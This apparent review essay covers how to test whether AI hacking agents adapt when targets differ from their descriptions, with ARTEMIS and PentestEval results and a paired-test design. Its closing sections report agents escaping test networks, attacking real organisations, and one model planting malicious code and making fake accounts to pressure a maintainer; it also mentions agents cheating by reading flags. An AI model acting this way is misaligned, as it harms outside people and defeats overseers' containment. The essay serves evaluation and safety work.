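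ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could control a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that lets people operate a computer remotely from a web page. ARTEMIS struggled to operate the page, so it searched online for known flaws in that version of TinyPilot. It found some minor configuration faults, reported them and moved on. After changing its plan, it relied on published information about the product instead of examining the target directly, so it missed the more serious weakness.

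ARTEMIS usually reported a weakness as soon as it found one and moved on too early, while the best professionals tended to build on what they found. ARTEMIS was better at following up several leads because it could assign a separate agent to each one. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether ARTEMIS could find four weaknesses it had missed. They ran the GPT-5 version once per weakness at each of five levels of help, from detailed hints to only the machine's name, with up to two hours per run. It found the intended weakness in 8 of the 20 runs, including three of four with the most detailed hints and one of four with only the machine's name. Because it found each weakness at least once, the researchers conclude that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them.

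That agrees with the experiments on noticing, but it rests on single runs, which are unreliable. According to the results table, ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot weakness when given only the machine's name and missed it when given the most detailed hints. The paper's text gives a different account of which hints worked.

Six of the professionals exploited a weakness in a server's management page. An older server had the same weakness, but its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers could not open the page, and all the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS reached the older server with a command-line tool and exploited it. Working without a browser helped ARTEMIS here, although it had caused ARTEMIS to miss the TinyPilot weakness. How well an agent adapts therefore depends partly on whether its tools suit the particular difference it meets.

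The scaffold also affected performance. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 on the university network and CyAgent scored 19.4. On Cybench, a set of CTF challenges, the same two combinations solved 48.6% and 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. CyAgent stopped working on the network after just under two hours, and Codex stopped in under 20 minutes. An agent can solve a short puzzle without being able to keep track of a large network, so its CTF score is a weak predictor of how well it will do on one.

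Each combination of scaffold and model ran only once on the full network, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Participants had less than the one to two weeks that a typical penetration test lasts, and a longer test would have given both people and agents more chance to return to leads they had dropped.

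## Designing a test of adaptation

To measure how much trouble a wrong description causes, an assessor can give the same agent pairs of tasks that differ in only one feature of the target. Neither Zero Energy nor the university network can provide this measurement.

Researchers can build a paired test mostly from existing tasks, with a repeat of the original task as the baseline. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 16 papers on AI-driven attacks and recommended extending existing test systems, creating baselines and adding qualitative analysis to the scores.

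### Three runs of each task

The agent attempts every task in at least three conditions:

- *Original.* The target matches the description that the agent receives.
- *Unchanged rerun.* The target and the description stay the same, and the agent starts afresh.
- *Variant.* The assessor changes one feature of the target but gives the agent the original description.

The rerun shows how often the outcome changes by chance alone, provided nothing carries over from one run to the next. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) destroyed and rebuilt each target before every run so files left behind by one attack could not affect the next. The agent's notes and memory also need to be reset before each run.

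If the budget allows, it is worth adding a fourth condition in which the agent attacks the variant with a corrected description. If the agent fails there too, the variant is probably just harder to attack. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison by telling agents what had changed.

Changing one feature at a time lets the assessor attribute a drop in performance to that feature. Combinations of changes need separate tests, because together they can lower performance more than their individual effects would suggest, as they did in Evolve-CTF.

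The model, its reasoning setting, the scaffold and the budget must be the same in every condition. The budget must also leave room for recovery. If the limit is 50 steps and the agent typically needs 45 to solve the original, a recovery that takes ten steps will look like a failure to adapt. If the developer may update the model during the test, the assessor should alternate between conditions rather than finish all the originals first.

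### Changes that keep or break the strategy

Some variants leave the original strategy workable, while others make it fail. The two kinds need different checks before the test, and their results mean different things.

| | The strategy still works | The strategy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The payroll server has a new address | The vendor has fixed the flaw that the plan uses |
| Check before the test | The original solution works once its details are updated | The original solution fails and a different one works |
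| What a success shows | The agent replaced the outdated details | The agent found another way to the goal |
| What a failure may mean | The agent relied on the old details, or the change added work | The agent kept to the old plan, or the new route was too hard |

An agent can do well on the variants in the middle column by filling in the new details of a remembered strategy. That skill is useful to an attacker, but doing well on these variants is little evidence of what the agent would do if the strategy failed. Averaging the two columns hides the difference between the agent's results on them. An agent that succeeds on 95% of one set and 50% of the other would get a combined score of about 73%.

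For variants that break the strategy, the assessor must also check that the agent's own attack depended on the changed feature. If the write-up uses a flaw in the web shop but the agent solved the original with a weak password, fixing the flaw creates no mismatch for that agent. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem by building each variant from a recorded success, but such a variant blocks only the route that one agent took. Another agent may take a different route and score higher without being better at adapting. To compare agents fairly, an assessor can use the same variants for all of them and report how many of each agent's original routes the changes affected.

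### A worked example

In an invented example, an assessor has 50 tasks and one strategy-breaking variant of each. The agent solves 40 of the originals and 28 of the variants.

| | Variant solved | Variant failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| Original failed | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 28 | 22 | 50 |

The success rate fell from 80% to 56%. *Retention*, the share of solved originals that the agent also solves as variants, is 27 of 40, or 67.5%. With only 40 tasks, its rough 95% range is 52% to 80%.

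The exact McNemar test asks whether luck could explain the drop. Like the CyberBinGym comparison of runs with and without descriptions, it counts only the tasks whose outcome changed, here 14. If the variants were no harder for the agent than the originals, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1, in either direction, would be:

p = 2 × [C(14, 0) + C(14, 1)] / 2^14 = 30 / 16,384 ≈ 0.002

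Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the drop or identify its cause. It also assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten tasks built on the same web program may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one.

An assessor who tests several kinds of mismatch needs a stricter threshold. With four tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. A common correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, and here the result would still be below 0.01.

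#### What selecting the successes does

On the unchanged rerun, the agent solves 37 of the same 40 tasks. So about 3 of the 13 losses would be expected without any change to the target, and the change probably caused the other 10 or so. With only 40 tasks, the expected number of losses without a change could plausibly be anything from 1 to 8.

The agent solves fewer of the selected tasks on the rerun because some of the successes that selected them were lucky, as with the hardened programs in CyberBinGym, not because it has got worse. An agent that always solves 34 of the 50 tasks, solves 12 half the time and never solves the other 4 would produce these numbers on average. Its first run would solve 34 + 6 = 40. On the rerun, it would solve the same 34 but only 3 of the 6 it had been lucky with, or 37 of the original 40. It would also solve 3 of the 6 it had been unlucky with, so its overall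 score would still be 40.

An assessor who reran only the 40 tasks that the agent first solved would see the three losses and miss the three gains. Retention has this bias because it starts from those 40 successes. The McNemar test avoids it by comparing gains with losses, but only if the assessor runs the variants of all 50 tasks. Every condition should therefore include the ten tasks that the agent failed at first.

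Dividing the retention rate on the variants by the rate on the rerun removes most of the bias. The agent kept 67.5% of its successes on the variants and 92.5% on the rerun, which gives 73% as an estimate of r, the chance that the agent recovers from a mismatch of this kind. This estimate assumes that every original attack depended on the changed feature and that bad luck is equally common with and without the change.

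Several runs in each condition would be better than one, because the assessor could then compare average success rates for each task and wouldn't have to treat any particular run as the first. Extra runs are most useful on tasks with uncertain results. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running those tasks until the estimate is precise enough.

#### What the traces add

Next, the assessor reads the traces of the 13 losses.

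| What the trace shows | Losses |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the plan never reached the agent's context | 3 |
| The evidence was in the context, but the agent kept its plan | 6 |
| The evidence was in the context and the agent changed its plan, but it still failed | 4 |

The agent saw the contrary evidence in 10 of the 13 cases and changed its plan in 4 of those. "Saw" means only that the evidence was in the text the model could read, as "discovery" does in the planted-solution tests. In the other six cases, the agent may have overlooked the evidence in some and noticed it but carried on in others. The four changed plans may have been bad choices, or good ones that the agent could not carry out.

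The 40% rate of plan changes (4 in 10) comes from failures alone, so the assessor also has to read the successes. If the agent saw the evidence and changed its plan in all 27 successful variants as well, the overall rate is 31 of 37, or 84%. About three of the losses would probably have happened anyway, and the traces may not show which ones.

Deciding whether an agent "changed its plan" involves judgement, so two people should label each trace independently, as in the study by Deng and colleagues. It also helps to hide the outcome from the labellers, because someone who knows that a run failed may be quicker to call the agent stubborn.

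### Scoring each stage separately

An assessor can also locate a failure by giving the agent the correct result of one stage and testing only the next. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with 346 tasks built from 12 vulnerable web systems. Fixed scanning tools collected the initial information about each system. Three experts then independently attacked every system until they succeeded, and a panel of five checked and merged their solutions into reference answers for the later stages.

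| Stage | What the model has to do | Score | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | List weaknesses that the system might have | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering | Discard weaknesses whose preconditions the system doesn't meet | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Decision-making | Rank the weaknesses to try next, given the last response | Agreement with the experts' ranking and top choices | 0.25 |
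| Exploit generation | Write an attack that works | Share of attacks that worked | 0.26 |
| Exploit revision | Correct an attack after an error message | Share of errors corrected | 0.60 |

Three of these stages correspond to parts of adaptation. Filtering compares a description of a weakness with what is known about the target, decision-making includes switching to another route, and revision means repairing a failed step.

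The scores are easy to misread because they use different scales. Overlap is the number of items that appear on both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If the experts list four weaknesses and the model lists five, three of which match, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The decision-making score multiplies a rank correlation by the overlap between the top choices. If a model's ranking correlates with the experts' at 0.8 and it shares one of three top choices with them, it scores only 0.27. So an average decision-making score of 0.25 doesn't show that models chose correctly a quarter of the time, or that decision-making was harder for them than revision.

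Comparisons within a stage are safer. Yang and colleagues also ranked the weaknesses by their standard severity ratings, which don't depend on how the target responds. This fixed ranking scored 0.245, almost the same as the average model, so the models' assessment of the situation seems to have added very little.

An overall success rate would hide differences in how well a model handles each step. Claude 3.7 had the highest filtering score of the nine models, 0.78, but only 11% of its exploits worked, the same share as for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The individual results for revision are less trustworthy, because six of the nine published scores for correcting scripts are identical to the same models' exploit-generation scores, which looks like a copying error.

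All nine models are far weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores are mostly of historical interest. The method also has two limits as a test of adaptation. First, each stage starts from the right answer, so the model never has to discover that an earlier conclusion was wrong. An assessor could test this by supplying a plausible wrong answer, such as an outdated version number, and checking whether the agent corrects it. Second, a model loses marks for a workable route that the experts didn't think of. This matters more as models improve. For example, nobody could have written reference answers for Zero Energy.

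#### Supplying the right flaw

Yu and colleagues used a simpler, two-stage version. An attack system first had to examine a web target and identify its flaw by CVE number. If it got the number wrong, the researchers paused the run, gave it the correct one and let it try to exploit the flaw. They tested five open-source systems, all running Gemini 3 Pro, on the same 50 targets. In a second condition, the systems also had a library of proof-of-concept templates.

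| System | Identified, no templates | Exploited, no templates | Identified, with templates | Exploited, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58% | 58% | 86% | 80% |
| RedAmon | 56% | 58% | 86% | 74% |
| Decepticon | 48% | 48% | 88% | 70% |
| NeuroSploit | 52% | 54% | 84% | 62% |

The paper reports a substantial gap between the two skills because it compares exploitation with templates, which reached 90%, to identification without them, which stayed around 50%. The gap nearly disappears when both skills are compared under the same condition. Without templates, the five systems together identified 54% of the flaws and exploited 57%. With templates, four of the five were better at identifying flaws than at exploiting them.

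The stronger evidence for separating the stages comes from 51 cases without templates in which a system named the wrong flaw, was given the right number and then succeeded. If these cases come from the 250 runs summarised in the table, as their place in the paper suggests, the systems exploited 51 of the 116 flaws they had failed to identify (44%) and 91 of the 134 they had identified (68%). An ordinary start-to-finish test would probably have recorded only those 91 successes (36% of runs) and missed the other 51.

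The flaws that the systems identified themselves may also have been easier to exploit, which would explain the difference between 68% and 44%. A system can also give a wrong answer despite understanding the target, for example by describing a flaw correctly but giving the wrong number, or by finding a different flaw that is just as real.

Besides correctly describing the target, the CVE number can prompt the model to recall a published attack on that flaw. Yu and colleagues suggest that future tests give only the location and general category of the weakness, so the model has to construct the attack itself. In an adaptation test, that would keep a recalled answer from counting as skilled execution.

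### Other explanations for a changed score

A lower score on the variants can have causes unrelated to adaptation, the most basic being that a variant doesn't work. Suppose the assessor in the worked example finds that 4 of the 13 lost variants were impossible because the change had broken the target. Excluding those four pairs leaves 9 losses and 1 gain, and raises retention from 67.5% to 75% and the p-value from 0.002 to about 0.02. Running a reference solution on every variant before the test catches broken variants, and running it again afterwards catches targets that broke during the test.

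Models also refuse tasks, as Claude Code and MAPTA did on the university network. If a change makes the target look more like a real company, a model may attack the original and refuse the variant. Yang and colleagues recorded explicit refusals separately from failures, which is right for measuring capability. An estimate of what members of the public could do with the model should count refusals as failures.

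It is harder to tell when a budget was too short, because an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a recovery gets much the same score as one that never changed its plan. In Evolve-CTF, nearly all failures occurred at the token limit. AISI found that raising compute limits changes agents' measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. An assessor can report how many runs ended at the limit in each condition, then repeat some of them with a larger budget.

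Contamination raises the score on the originals, which makes retention look worse. Suppose agent A solves 20 originals by skill and another 20 from memory, then solves the variants of 20 of those 40. Agent B solves 20 originals by skill, then solves the variants of 18 of them. A's retention is 50% and B's is 90%, although A solved more variants. A government that wants to know how dangerous the agents are should therefore look at the success rate on variants as well as retention. Test designers can help prevent agents from solving originals from memory by using random values that change with each run and flaws disclosed after training.

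Successful runs also need checking, because an agent can get the flag without adapting to the target, for example by reading it from a badly protected test file. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Saturated tasks produce the opposite problem, because an agent that solves everything shows no drop. AISI now has this problem with both Astra models, even on Zero Energy. An agent that succeeds on all 50 of 50 variants could still fail up to 6% of similar tasks. Time, cost and number of steps can reveal differences that success rates no longer show, as they did in the experiments with false clues.

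### Keeping the agent inside the test

A test of adaptation blocks the agent's planned route and rewards it for finding another. If the test's boundary is weak, the other route may lead outside the test. Attackers in the dynamic cyber ranges also looked outside when they were blocked.

An incident with more serious consequences became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its frontier models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the agents got past network controls meant to block internet access and that the attack compromised four services in all. Security experts told Alspach that the most capable models may need a test environment with no connection to other networks.

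In the same month, AISI found that its own tests had affected outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run one challenge 122 times with several models and given the agents open internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations without permission. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

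Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. The other was among the 79 runs with other models, so the risk evidently depends heavily on the model. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

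Making sure that the task has a solution inside the boundary isn't enough. OpenAI explains that AISI judged one agent's actions unsanctioned partly because the agent didn't need them to complete the task, but an agent that hasn't found the intended solution may not know that one exists.

#### When the testers' description is wrong

Sometimes testers describe the test itself incorrectly to the agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise reports that some models took offensive actions in the real world after its test environments unintentionally gave them internet access.

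An agent in that position needs to notice that its instructions are wrong and stop. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations to see how Mythos 5 reasoned. The model often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models.

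The first of those findings complicates the design of variants, because the target in an adaptation test differs from its description on purpose, which gives an agent some reason to treat any surprising machine as part of the exercise. The second finding suggests that correcting the agent's beliefs would not always be enough. A written rule about which systems are off limits still helps in judging the agent's behaviour, but it can't be the only barrier between the agent and those systems.

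#### The changes of October 2026

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes made before most testing resumed. AISI tightened its controls on internet access and no longer provides that access as standard in its cyber tests. It also began monitoring runs in progress and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. Later that month, OpenAI also restricted internet access for frontier models during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

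Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, gives more general advice. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, limiting its permissions, using login details that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

Cutting off the internet makes a test less like a real attack, since real attackers can look up advisories and download tools. But in a paired test, it also lets the assessor give the agent an offline library with the same manuals and advisories in every condition. On the open internet, the agent might find a write-up of the original task in one run and not in the next, or somebody might publish one halfway through the test.

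The assessor must also decide in advance how to score runs where the agent tries to leave the test environment. Counting such a run as a success rewards the behaviour, while counting it as an ordinary failure hides the behaviour and makes the agent look less capable. The safest rule is to stop the run and report it separately.

The paired design can then show whether obstacles make such attempts more likely. Suppose the agent tries to leave in 1 of 50 unchanged reruns and 8 of 50 variants, but never in both versions of the same task. The exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.04, which would be some evidence that blocking the planned route contributed. For safety, the exits should lead only to imitation accounts and services inside the sealed environment.
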